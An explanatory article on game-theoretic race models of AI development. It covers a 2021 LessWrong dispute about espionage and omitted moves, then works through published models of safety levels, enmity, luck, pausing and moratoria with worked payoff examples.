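# Can game theory predict what AI developers will do? Race models and the problem of omitted moves

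## The 2021 dispute and the basics of a game model

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Economists and political scientists have used it since the middle of the twentieth century to study price wars, auctions and nuclear deterrence, and since the 2010s a small number of papers have applied it to the companies and states that compete to build advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Most of these papers address the worry that a developer who takes time over safety may lose to one who doesn't, so that all of them cut corners even if none wants to. Writers on AI policy have used such models to argue variously that developers must race, that they can safely pause, and that they should keep their work secret. People disagree about whether the models can support any of this advice, and a short argument on the discussion site LessWrong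 in 2021 raised most of the points at issue.

### The argument about espionage

The argument took place under a post called *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, by a user named GAA. Most of the post is a history of Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb. Spies made up less than 0.1% of the project's staff, but they took about 10,000 pages of technical material. The material included the design of the plutonium implosion bomb, which two spies supplied separately and the Soviets copied for their first test in August 1949. The historian David Holloway thought the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without the spies, so they saved it perhaps two or three years. Another historian, Michael Gordin, leaves open whether the spying saved any time, because Soviet scientists checked the material so laboriously, but he grants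 that it spared them a good deal of uncertainty. GAA thinks even this limited help could have mattered. Stalin refused to back a North Korean invasion of the South in 1948 but backed one in 1950, partly because he believed his own bomb would deter the Americans.

GAA then linked espionage to danger from AI through two game models of technological races, one by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman and a later one by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe. In both, the risk of disaster rises with enmity, which means how much worse a developer finds a rival's safe success than its own. GAA argued that spying increases enmity, and gave the example of the spy Alan Nunn May, whose discovery in 1946 may have made governments less likely to hand control of nuclear weapons to international bodies. Spying also helps laggards catch up, which makes the race more dangerous in the first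 model but sometimes less dangerous in the second. GAA judged that the extra enmity would outweigh any benefit from a closer race, and concluded that espionage between AI projects probably raises existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of some comparably permanent disaster). People who worry about that risk would then have a reason to oppose spying even if they did not care which project won. GAA qualified this advice by warning that secrecy, the obvious remedy, could make AI systems harder to understand, and that background checks might cause the more conscientious projects to lose some of their talent.

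One unpersuaded reader of *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* asked whether either model considered what competitors might do besides running their own research and deciding how careful to be. Somebody who believed in a "hard takeoff" (a very fast jump to overwhelming capability) and suspected that a rival was far ahead might bomb the rival, start a conventional war, get a government to restrict it or cut off its resources. Private companies would probably lack the most dramatic of these options, but they could still use every commercial dirty trick. Outsiders who did no AI research might also step in, so even the list of players was uncertain. The reader doubted that anyone could build a game model that gives reliable insight into such a question, because a model that omits "even one possible real-world move" may "fail catastrophically".

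The same reader also objected that a comfortable lead makes room for safety work only if the leader knows about it. If secrecy is effective, the leader doesn't know and should prudently assume that rivals are at least level, which is a reason to do as little safety work as it can get away with. The reader also thought spying would add little to enmity, since even allies spy on one another when the stakes are high.

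Another reader answered that this scepticism was radical and "proves too much", meaning that the same reasoning would lead to absurd conclusions elsewhere. Anyone who applied it consistently would make basically no guesses about the future. The critic disagreed, replying that game theory in particular is brittle, meaning that a small change in a model's structure can reverse its conclusion. Nobody had used any other method in this case, and other methods might still be convincing. The critic conceded that the effects of espionage may be unusually hard to foresee, and added in a later edit that having no predictions left would not show the argument to be wrong, because useful predictions might just be unavailable, however much people want them.

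GAA also replied, more mildly, that a project can hide its techniques while its general level of capability is public, in which case rivals know the size of the lead without spying. GAA was then asked how anyone would arrange honest and credible disclosure of capabilities. GAA called the criticism about moves "outside the game" interesting, but was unsure whether it was correct and whether the models needed to change to meet it.

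The critic was unfair on one point, because GAA relied on more than game theory. Its claim that spying breeds enmity rests on Cold War history and would hold even if both race models failed. But the next step, from more enmity and a smaller lead to a greater chance of an AI disaster, does come from the models, and a move they leave out could invalidate it.

### What goes into a game model

A game model is a formal description of players, their moves, what each player knows, and what each gains from every combination of moves. The players may be companies, states or individuals. A move is an action that a player can choose, and a player's action set is the list of moves the modeller gives that player. In work on AI races, these lists tend to be short. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), each team can either follow or ignore safety precautions at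 every step of development. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), Fernández Domingos and Han gave their human participants a similar pair of options, Safe and Unsafe. In the Armstrong model, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes it, a developer picks any level of safety between 0 and 1. This gives the developer infinitely many moves, but all of them are choices of safety level, so the model leaves out actions such as lobbying, stealing and suing.

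A payoff is a number that represents how much a player values an outcome. The table below gives invented payoffs for two developers, A and B, who each choose once, at the same time. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B plays Safe | B plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **A plays Safe** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A plays Unsafe** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best reply is the move that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. If B plays Safe, A gets 3 from Safe and 4 from Unsafe. If B plays Unsafe, A gets 0 from Safe and 1 from Unsafe. Unsafe is A's best reply in both cases. B faces the same payoffs, so Unsafe is always its best reply too. An equilibrium (in full, a Nash equilibrium) is a combination of moves in which each is a best reply to the others, so no player can gain by changing only its own move. The only equilibrium here is the bottom right cell, where both developers play Unsafe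 and get 1 each, although both would get 3 if they both played Safe.

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting (here, playing Unsafe) whatever the other does, though both prefer joint cooperation to joint defection. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents the case for racing to artificial general intelligence, roughly a system as capable as people across most intellectual work, as a game of this form. It adds that only the order of the payoffs should matter. Replacing each 4 with a 40, for example, would leave Unsafe as the best reply to either choice. The paper then rejects the case for racing, partly because racing makes opponents more likely to race. In the table, A and B choose at the same moment, so A's choice cannot influence B's. Modelling that influence requires a different game, not just different payoffs.

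If each 4 drops to a 2, perhaps because an accident at one developer would also hurt the other, Safe becomes the best reply to Safe (3 rather than 2), while Unsafe remains the best reply to Unsafe (1 rather than 0). The game is now a Stag Hunt, in which joint cooperation and joint defection are both equilibria and both players prefer joint cooperation. The name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together, though each can catch a hare alone.

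In a Stag Hunt, A's choice depends on how much it trusts B. Suppose A thinks that B will play Safe with probability *p*. Safe then gives A 3*p* on average, while Unsafe gives 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1, so Safe is the better choice only if *p* is above one half. The size of the payoffs matters here as well as their order. If the 2 were 2.9, the game would still be a Stag Hunt, but A would have to be about 91% sure that B would play Safe before Safe was the better choice.

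The last ingredient is information, meaning what each player knows when it chooses. If B sees A's move before choosing, the trust problem in the Stag Hunt disappears, because A can play Safe knowing that B's best reply is also Safe. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both still play Unsafe, because A can foresee that B would answer Safe with Unsafe. Players may also be unsure about facts that affect their payoffs, such as how capable a rival is. Modellers then usually look for a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, in which each player's plan is the best reply on average, given what that player knows and believes. The LessWrong dispute over secrecy was about information in this sense. As GAA noted in reply to the critic, a close race leads to corner-cutting in the Armstrong model only when projects know how they stand against their competitors.

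### Prediction, guidance and explanation

People use tables like this one to predict what players will do or to advise them on what to do, and participants in the LessWrong thread switch between the two uses mostly without saying so. The critic attacked predictions, although GAA had mostly offered advice.

A prediction is a claim about what real developers will do. It depends on the model's players, moves and payoffs being close enough to the real ones, and on real people choosing somewhat as the model's players do. If the game has more than one equilibrium, something outside the model must also determine which one people will reach. In the Stag Hunt, for example, the payoffs alone don't determine whether A and B will both be careful or both be reckless.

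Guidance is advice on what to do, and it sometimes requires less than prediction does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, A doesn't need to forecast B's move, because Unsafe gives A a better outcome either way. In the Stag Hunt, A's best move depends entirely on what B will do, so the guidance is only as good as the forecast. GAA's guidance was for people outside the race. It required the view that more spying means more risk, but no view about who would win.

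Some game theorists doubt that their subject gives practical guidance. Bellemare quotes an interview in which Ariel Rubinstein, one of the most prominent, said that he "categorically cannot see any case where game theory could be helpful". Bellemare had also come to find the theory's applications limited. Rubinstein's view is opinion rather than evidence, though he has professional reasons to think otherwise.

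An explanation here means an account of how something could happen. The Prisoner's Dilemma table shows how two developers who would both prefer a safe race can end up in an unsafe one without malice, stupidity or misunderstanding on either side. This is useful to know even if no actual pair of companies has those payoffs. The main conclusion of Fernández Domingos and Han is also an explanation in this sense. They conclude that unsafe development *can* emerge from early momentum, an opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind, as well as from a taste for risk. They then suggest that policy should concentrate on reducing competitive pressure. That is guidance, and it depends on real developers being enough like paired volunteers in an experiment.

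Explanations of this sort may also be too easy to construct. *Is Game Theory in Trouble?* (2007), a post on an economics blog, quotes an argument about economic interactions such as competition among a few large firms. According to the argument, under fairly weak conditions, a modeller can choose the available strategies (complete plans of play) so that any particular feasible outcome is a Nash equilibrium, and usually the only one, provided the outcome gives each player at least what it could secure for itself. If anything similar holds for AI developers, a model in which they race is weak evidence that they will race, since a modeller who listed different strategies could have had them stop. *What’s wrong with game theory* (2005), another blog post, criticises the choice of strategies in much the same way but accepts that game theory can be a source of insight, citing Thomas Schelling,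 the economist who wrote on bargaining and nuclear deterrence.

The 2021 thread left several questions open. One is how much it harms a model to omit a move, meaning an action that a real player has but the model's action set lacks. The critic thought that a single omission might ruin a model, but a table with a missing row can have the same equilibrium as the full table, and neither side said which missing rows matter. Another is whether the same doubt applies to other forecasts. If every forecast rests on somebody's list of possibilities, the critic may have no principled reason to single out game models, unless they depend on their lists in some special way. Even if the critic was right about game models, developers and governments still have to decide whether to race, pause or keep secrets, and they need to know how useful a prediction is when it may be badly wrong.

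## Race models in which developers choose how careful to be

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) asked how careful a developer will be about safety if being careful slows it down. Later authors have added luck, time and limited budgets to their model, and some recent models also let developers stop. The older models are still worth working through by hand because they are small enough that a reader can see exactly which assumption produces which conclusion.

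### The winner's safety level

Each team has a fixed capability and picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, there is a disaster. The losers' precautions don't affect the risk, because only the winner's AI runs.

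A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave aside teams with enmity above 1, which would prefer a disaster to a rival's success. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* points out that a payoff of 0 for everyone implies that a disaster hurts all the teams equally.

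Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader wins with safety *S*, the laggard gets (1 − *e*)*S*, since the rival's AI succeeds with probability *S*. To win instead, the laggard has to make up for its lower capability by taking fewer precautions, which means a safety level just below *S* − *d*. Its own AI would then succeed with almost that probability, so winning is worth just under *S* − *d* to it. Overtaking pays if

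*S* − *d* > (1 − *e*)*S*, or, rearranged, *S* > *d*/*e*.

A leader that wants to stay ahead can therefore choose a safety level of at most *d*/*e*, or 1 if *d*/*e* is larger than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula for the top team and the same reason for it, which is that at this level the second team's gain from winning no longer makes up for the extra risk.

They don't give the laggard's safety level, although the leader's choice depends on it. If the laggard were more careful, the leader could be more careful too and still win. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) gives the laggard's level as (1 − *e*) times the leader's. The two scores are then equal, so the result holds only if the leader wins the tie.

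*d*/*e* is the highest safety level the leader chooses in any equilibrium. In other equilibria, the leader takes less care, down to a safety level of *d*, because the laggard has chosen a level so low that it would regret winning. These equilibria are not very believable, since the laggard would never do worse, and might do better, by being more careful. They also disappear if luck plays any part in the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that the race then has a single equilibrium, which approaches *d*/*e* as the role of luck shrinks to zero.

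With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. The laggard chooses 0.2. If the leader tried a level of 0.6, the laggard could win with just under 0.4, which is worth more to it than the 0.3 it would get by losing. If the leader chooses 0.4, the laggard gets 0.2 by losing and slightly less than 0.2 by overtaking, so it keeps its level at 0.2. Both teams would prefer a race with full precautions, in which the leader would get 1 and the laggard 0.5. But the laggard could then win with a level just under 0.8, so full precautions are not an equilibrium.

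The chance of disaster changes quickly with either number:

| | Lead 0.1 | Lead 0.2 | Lead 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Enmity 0.25** | 60% | 20% | 0% |
| **Enmity 0.5** | 80% | 60% | 20% |
| **Enmity 1** | 90% | 80% | 60% |

If the teams are exactly level and there is any enmity between them, the leader's safety is 0 and disaster is certain. This result comes from the scoring rule, under which the smallest advantage decides the race, so two level teams keep dropping precautions to get ahead until neither has any left. Nobody knows how to measure *d* or *e* for a real developer, so the directions in the table are more useful than the percentages.

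### Knowing less, and having more rivals

Armstrong and colleagues also modeled races in which teams know less. In this version, the model draws each team's capability at random from between 0 and μ. When μ is large, differences in capability usually outweigh anything a team can gain by skimping on safety.

If no team knows any capability, even its own, all of them choose the same level *s*. The authors thought AI research in 2013 was close to this case, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. With *n* teams, a small cut of size ε raises a team's chance of winning by about ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *es* to the team, so it gains about *es*ε/μ. The cut also makes its AI more dangerous in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*. The gain equals the loss when *s* = μ/(*en*), again capped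 at 1. If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), so more capable teams are more careful.

Putting an enmity of 0.5 into the paper's formulas gives these overall chances of disaster:

| Teams and range | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2 teams, μ = 1** | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| **5 teams, μ = 1** | 60% | 72% | 67% |
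| **2 teams, μ = 5** | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| **5 teams, μ = 5** | 0% | 1% | 22% |

Armstrong and colleagues' results only partly support the claim in their abstract that the danger grows as teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. Complete ignorance is never more dangerous than the alternatives, but making private knowledge public lowers the risk in the first two rows and raises it in the last two. When each team knows only its own capability, a reckless winner must have low capability, and such a team can win only if all the others are weak too, which becomes very unlikely as μ grows. When capabilities are public, a reckless winner only needs a runner-up close behind, which is much more common.

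In this model, a leader that can't see its rivals doesn't have to skimp on safety, because each team knows the range that capabilities come from. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 5, any team whose capability is above 1.5 takes full precautions without knowing anything specific about its rival. The critic in the 2021 thread, who expected such a leader to skimp, could fairly reply that real developers don't know the range either.

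Extra teams always increase the danger when capabilities are public. They also increase it when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, unless μ is so large that every team still takes full precautions after the newcomers join. They can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and μ is high, because a weak team is then less likely to win. The paper's practical advice is mostly to reduce enmity and the number of teams by building trust, sharing technology, agreeing on common aims and encouraging teams to merge.

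### Adding luck

In real research the better team sometimes loses. Emery-Xu and colleagues kept the choice of a safety level but replaced the rule that the highest score always wins. In their model, two states compete, and each one's chance of winning rises smoothly with its lead in score. How fast it rises depends on *m*, which they call decisiveness. If *m* is 0, the race is a coin toss. A state with a lead of 0.1 wins about 62% of the time if *m* is 5 and over 99% of the time if *m* is 50. Low decisiveness suits a technology that nobody yet knows how to build, and high decisiveness suits one that improves on something familiar.

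When luck helps decide the winner, a level race no longer ends in certain disaster, because cutting safety does less to improve a state's chance of winning. If two states are level and know it, a small cut ε in safety raises a state's chance of winning by *m*ε/4, and winning is worth *es* more than losing. The expected loss from the added risk of disaster is ε/2, because the state would have won half the time anyway. The gain and loss balance at *s* = 2/(*me*), capped at 1. With enmity of 0.5, that gives a 20% chance of disaster at *m* = 5 and 60% at *m* = 10.

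Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore reach a different conclusion about information, finding that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when the race is highly decisive. When capabilities are public, two states that see they are far apart compete less, but two that see they are close cut safety drastically. In their example, with μ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, public and private knowledge are equally risky at a decisiveness of about 6, where a lead of 0.1 wins roughly 65% of the time. Below that, publishing capabilities makes the race safer. Anyone who uses such a model to argue for secrecy therefore needs a view about how much research success depends on luck.

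Emery-Xu and colleagues also considered races in which the eventual loser runs dangerous tests during the race. Each state then takes less care, because part of the benefit of its precautions goes to its rival. Their formula gives a quarter less safety when both states' precautions count equally than when only the winner's count, assuming enmity is 0.5 and neither state knows its own or its rival's capability.

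They illustrate the model with cases from the Cold War. In the late 1950s the United States believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, so it built its own quickly. By 1961, when it learned of its mistake, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The authors interpret this as a case of a state taking risks because it thinks it is weak and cannot see its rival clearly. The cases fit the model only loosely. The authors chose just one for each combination of small or large gap and public or private knowledge, and building missiles fast isn't obviously the same as skimping on precautions.

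### A race that takes time

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022), a draft marked preliminary, models a race over many rounds, so that waiting can be worthwhile. Two states each have a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, which both can see. In every round, each state either waits or deploys a version of the technology no more advanced than its knowledge allows. After each round, a state below level 3 has a fixed chance of moving up a level, whether it waited or deployed.

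The risk depends on how well a state understands the version it deploys. A state at level 2 may deploy the level-2 version, which it barely understands, or the level-1 version, which is weaker but safer for it to use. A state at level 1 can only deploy a version it barely understands. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and cannot cause a disaster. Any other deployment may win the race, cause a disaster or do neither, in which case the race continues. The winner gets 0, the loser gets −*e*, and both get −1 in a disaster. Enmity (*e*) is again below 1, so both states prefer losing to a disaster.

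A single round shows the main idea. Let *p* be the chance that deploying the level-1 version ends the race, by victory or disaster. Let *R* be the chance of disaster if a level-1 state deploys it, and *r* the much smaller chance if a level-2 state does.

A laggard that is sure to lose if it waits gets −*e* by waiting. If it deploys, it gets −1 with probability *R*, 0 with probability *p* − *R*, and −*e* with probability 1 − *p*, when the attempt fizzles. Its expected payoff from deploying is −*R* − (1 − *p*)*e*, so deploying is better than waiting when *ep* > *R*.

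Now suppose the laggard has caught up, so both states are at level 2. Waiting gives each an even chance of losing, for an expected payoff of −*e*/2. Deploying the safer version gives −*r* − (1 − *p*)*e*/2, which is better when *ep* > 2*r*.

In one of the paper's illustrations, *R* is 11% and *r* is 1%. Suppose also that *p* is 20%. With enmity of 0.3, *ep* is 0.06, so a laggard does not deploy but tied states do, and the race becomes more dangerous when the laggard catches up. With enmity of 0.8, *ep* is 0.16. A laggard then deploys a version with an 11% chance of disaster per attempt, while tied states deploy one with a 1% chance, so a close race is safer than an uneven one. With enmity below 0.1, no state deploys anything until one of them has mastered it.

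In the full model, a state must also consider later rounds and what its rival may do in the meantime. Stafford and colleagues prove that, for suitable values of the other quantities, the same product of enmity and *p* still separates the three outcomes. The laggard starts to gamble at a different point than in the one-round version.

According to the public summary of *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard is dangerous only if the rivals are highly adversarial and its capability is fairly close to the leader's. A laggard that is hopelessly behind gives up. In the one-round version, if *p* falls to 10%, no enmity below 1 can make the gamble worthwhile. Extreme risk-taking therefore occurs when the laggard is moderately far behind, and helping a very weak laggard may simply make it dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed* warns against concluding that other countries should adjust the gap between great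 powers, and suggests that reducing enmity may work better. In its model, higher enmity never lowers the risk.

They also found that safer technology can make a race more dangerous. In an example with enmity of 0.3 and one state ahead, every state deploys its most advanced version if each deployment has less than about a 17% chance of causing disaster. When the chance is between about 17% and 20%, the laggard waits, and when it is higher, the leader waits too. An improvement from 18% to 16% therefore increases the overall danger, because the laggard then deploys instead of waiting. All these results describe the game's safest equilibrium. The game sometimes has several equilibria, and the authors acknowledge that real states may not reach the safest one.

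In *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), firms have a different reason to wait, because they can learn from a rival's experience. Competition can then push firms to deploy too early, as in the other models, or leave too few of them willing to deploy first.

### Dividing the industry among more firms

In the models above, precautions slow a team down, but no team has a budget to divide. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) gives each firm limited resources to split between speed and safety. Investing in speed improves a firm's chance of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, while investing in safety lowers the chance that AGI brings doom but delays its arrival.

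Their main result is that when an industry's fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of the pool goes into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to bring doom when it does. Armstrong and colleagues added teams without dividing anything among them, so each new team brought a new capability to the race. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues hold the pool fixed, so they can attribute the extra danger to competition alone.

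They also find a critical market size above which firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. In smaller markets, a firm that reaches AGI can expect to benefit. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI forward, but it raises the risk of doom on one side of the critical size and lowers it on the other. A cap on computing power might therefore reduce the risk in one market and increase it in another. They conclude that consolidation, regulation of resources, commitment devices (ways for a firm to bind itself in advance) and cautious entry by a public developer can each help in some environments.

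The effect of adding labs also depends on whether each new lab brings its own hazard. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that extra labs make each lab race harder if the total hazard at a given level of effort doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each new lab instead adds a fixed hazard, each lab may put less into research as the number of labs grows, although total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

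### The moves in each model

| Model | Players | Moves | When they choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Any number of teams | Any safety level from 0 to 1 | Once |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Two states | Any safety level from 0 to 1 | Once |
| Stafford and colleagues | Two states, or more in an extension | Wait, or deploy any version up to the state's own knowledge level | Every round until the race ends |
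| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Firms | Any division of resources between speed and safety | Once |

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, describe the models of Armstrong and Bueno de Mesquita as static games, in which each firm decides only once. A firm in such a game cannot respond to a rival's restraint, because it never sees any. The states in Stafford's race can respond, but a state that waits only holds off using its technology. Its knowledge keeps growing, as it would not if the state paused development.

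Some of the advice depends on moves that are not on these short lists. Armstrong and colleagues want teams to merge and to share technology, but no team in their game can do either. They compare a race of five teams with a race of two, or high enmity with low, and treat the difference as the benefit of making the change. That may be a fair estimate, but the model doesn't show whether the teams would agree to merge, or what the laggard would want in return. Stafford and Trager (2022) had to build a separate model, in *The IAEA Solution*, to study that kind of bargain. In their model, a leader can share some of its discoveries and a laggard can stay out of the race in exchange.

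## Race models in which developers can stop

The usual objection to pausing AI development is that whoever stops will lose to somebody who doesn't. In game theory terms, the objection is that the race is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Despite its title, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the American research institute RAND, found that this is true only for some payoffs.

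In their game, two countries each choose between a baseline pace of development and an accelerated one that neglects risk. Exactly one of them will get AGI and receive *A*, while the other receives a smaller amount, *B*. If both choose the same pace, they have equal chances of getting AGI. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to *x*, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose an amount *c*, which represents harm from misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers.

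If the rival stays at the baseline, accelerating raises a country's chance of coming first from one half to 1 − *x*. This gain is worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), but accelerating also lowers the country's payoff by *c*. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma if the gain exceeds *c*. If *c* is larger, the best reply to a rival at the baseline is to stay there too, and the game is a Stag Hunt. With *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.25, the gain is 2, so the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when *c* = 1 and a Stag Hunt when *c* = 3.

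If the rival accelerates, a country bears *c* whether or not it accelerates too, so *c* doesn't affect its choice. Accelerating still improves its chance of coming first, so joint acceleration is an equilibrium however large *c* is. This result depends on the assumption that one reckless country creates as much danger as two, and Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if two created more.

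The paper also considers a race with many rounds, in which AGI may arrive in any round and countries earn something from ordinary AI progress until it does. These interim earnings matter a great deal if AGI is unlikely to arrive in a given round. Suppose the chance is 10% per round and each country fixes its pace at the start. If accelerating alone earns a country 0.2 less per round than joint restraint, joint restraint can be an equilibrium even when *c* is somewhat smaller than the gain from accelerating. If accelerating alone earns 0.2 more, which seems likelier for a company with products to sell, joint restraint requires *c* to exceed the gain by at least 1.8. Countries that can punish each other can also cooperate by threatening to accelerate permanently if the other accelerates once.

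Neither country in this game can stop. AGI arrives whatever they choose, and the baseline is only a slower and safer way to develop it.

### When pausing is an equilibrium

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an August 2026 post by someone who teaches philosophy, gives each side the option of not building superintelligence at all. The post replies to two people who think a pause cannot hold. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that arms control would be extremely unstable in a close race. Hunter Ash argued that deterrence fails unless the probability of doom is well above 50%.

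If neither side builds, both get 0. If at least one side builds, there is a probability *q* of doom, in which case both lose *D*. Otherwise, the side that builds first gains *W* and the other loses *W*. If both build, each has an even chance of being first. The table shows one side's payoffs, with *W* = *D* = 10 in the last two columns.

| This side | Rival | Payoff to this side | *q* = 0.2 | *q* = 0.6 |
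|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Builds | Pauses | (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD* | 6 | −2 |
| Builds | Builds | −*qD* | −2 | −6 |
| Pauses | Builds | −(1 − *q*)*W* − *qD* | −10 | −10 |

When *q* is 0.2, building is better than pausing whether the rival pauses (6 rather than 0) or builds (−2 rather than −10). Both sides therefore build and get −2, although each would get 0 if both paused, so the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. When *q* is 0.6, the game is a Stag Hunt, because pausing becomes the best reply to pausing (0 rather than −2) while building remains the best reply to building (−6 rather than −10).

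The change happens where building alone is worth exactly as much as joint pausing. Pausing together is an equilibrium if

0 ≥ (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*, or, rearranged, *q* ≥ *W*/(*W* + *D*).

If *W* and *D* are equal, the threshold is 50%, so Ash's figure is about right for somebody who thinks doom is as bad as winning is good. If doom is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%. The post cites Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, and Elon Musk, who have both put the probability of doom at 10% or more. A 10% probability supports a pause only if they also think doom is at least nine times as bad as winning is good, and we can't infer that from the probabilities they gave.

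*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* answers people who worry mainly about losing to a rival by pointing out that the harm from losing does not appear in *W*/(*W* + *D*). But a side that fears losing needs more trust that its rival will pause. With *q* at 0.6, pausing is the better choice only for a side that is more than two-thirds sure the other will pause. If losing were three times as bad as winning is good, the side would have to be more than 80% sure. The game would still be a Stag Hunt, but mutual pausing would be harder to achieve. The post describes verification and assurance as the hard part.

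The zero for joint pausing also needs defending, because it depends on the pause lasting and on no third party building. One reader of the post objected that a leader might see fast progress as the difference between dying of old age and living more or less forever, which would make *W* very large. The author replied that heads of AI companies might think this way but that most people in government probably don't. The table also has no row for a side that pauses only if its rival does.

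### A moratorium between unequal states

The two sides in that table are equally capable. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, allows one state to be ahead. Two of its seven authors hold positions at the Future of Life Institute, which published a statement in 2025 calling for a prohibition on superintelligence.

Each state either races, with a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses, with none. "Pausing" means taking every precaution, and one of the states still wins in the end, so the moratorium delays superintelligence without ruling it out. The result depends on four quantities:

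- The capability gap is the frontrunner's lead over the laggard.
- The winner's advantage is how much better a safe win is than a safe loss. It runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the winner takes everything.
- The cost of catastrophe is measured against a safe win, which is worth 1. It can be larger than 1, whereas Armstrong and colleagues made a disaster no worse than the worst kind of defeat.
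- Roussel and colleagues describe technological uncertainty as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible. In their formula, though, somebody always wins, and the uncertainty works like luck. It is the inverse of what Emery-Xu and colleagues call decisiveness.

A state that races while its rival pauses competes as if its capability were 0.15 higher. Suppose two equally capable states have a winner's advantage of 1 and an uncertainty of 0.1. If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win, worth 0.5. If one races alone, its chance of winning rises to 82%, but 15% of those wins end in catastrophe. Racing alone is worth about 0.695 − 0.123*C*, where *C* is the harm from a catastrophe. This equals 0.5 when *C* is about 1.6, so a state will pause if its rival does when *C* is higher than that. When the rival races, the threshold is about 8.9, and a state that expects its rival to race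 will race too if *C* is lower than that.

Roussel and colleagues distinguish four situations by which outcomes are stable. Putting numbers into their formulas gives these ranges for the cost of catastrophe:

| Situation | Stable outcome | Level states | Frontrunner ahead by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below 1.6 | Below 1.4 |
| Subversion | Frontrunner pauses, laggard races | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 |
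| Trust | Both pause, or both race | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

Trust is a Stag Hunt. Subversion arises because the frontrunner is likely to win anyway, so it has little to gain from cutting corners, while the laggard can hope to win only by racing.

In Roussel and colleagues' formulas, a joint pause is stable at a lower cost between level states than between unequal ones, which fits an argument in Lawfare that a truce makes more sense the closer the race. But level states also need the most trust, because joint racing remains stable until the cost reaches 8.9. The range of costs in which racing is the only stable outcome is widest when one state has a modest lead of about 0.13, where it extends to about 3.1. These results complicate the paper's claim that preemption dominates between nearly level states because the temptation to sprint is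 greatest there.

A pause is easier to sustain when luck matters more or the winner's advantage is smaller. Doubling the uncertainty to 0.2 lowers the two figures for level states from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2. Reducing the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7, with the original uncertainty, lowers them to about 0.8 and 5.9.

The authors think there is little room for a moratorium now but that there will be more as governments come to see the danger as greater. Their evidence is open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments founded after the Bletchley summit of 2023. These show growing concern, but they don't show that any government thinks a catastrophe would harm it several times as much as winning would benefit it. The authors also point out that a state might have a third option, continuing development but putting more into safety, that is sometimes better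 than racing or pausing.

### Pacing at the speed of safety

In the moratorium game, each state chooses only once. Fudenberg and Koh instead study two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time. They wrote in September 2026, after Amodei had called for AI companies to "pace the frontier", meaning to develop AI no faster than safety work can keep up.

A firm's speed can be anything from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises at a fixed rate *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while neither firm's capability exceeds the threshold. While the more capable firm is above it, both firms face the same hazard, which is the chance per unit of time of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. The hazard never falls as the distance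 above the threshold grows. It also continues during a pause until the threshold catches up, because the dangerous system already exists.

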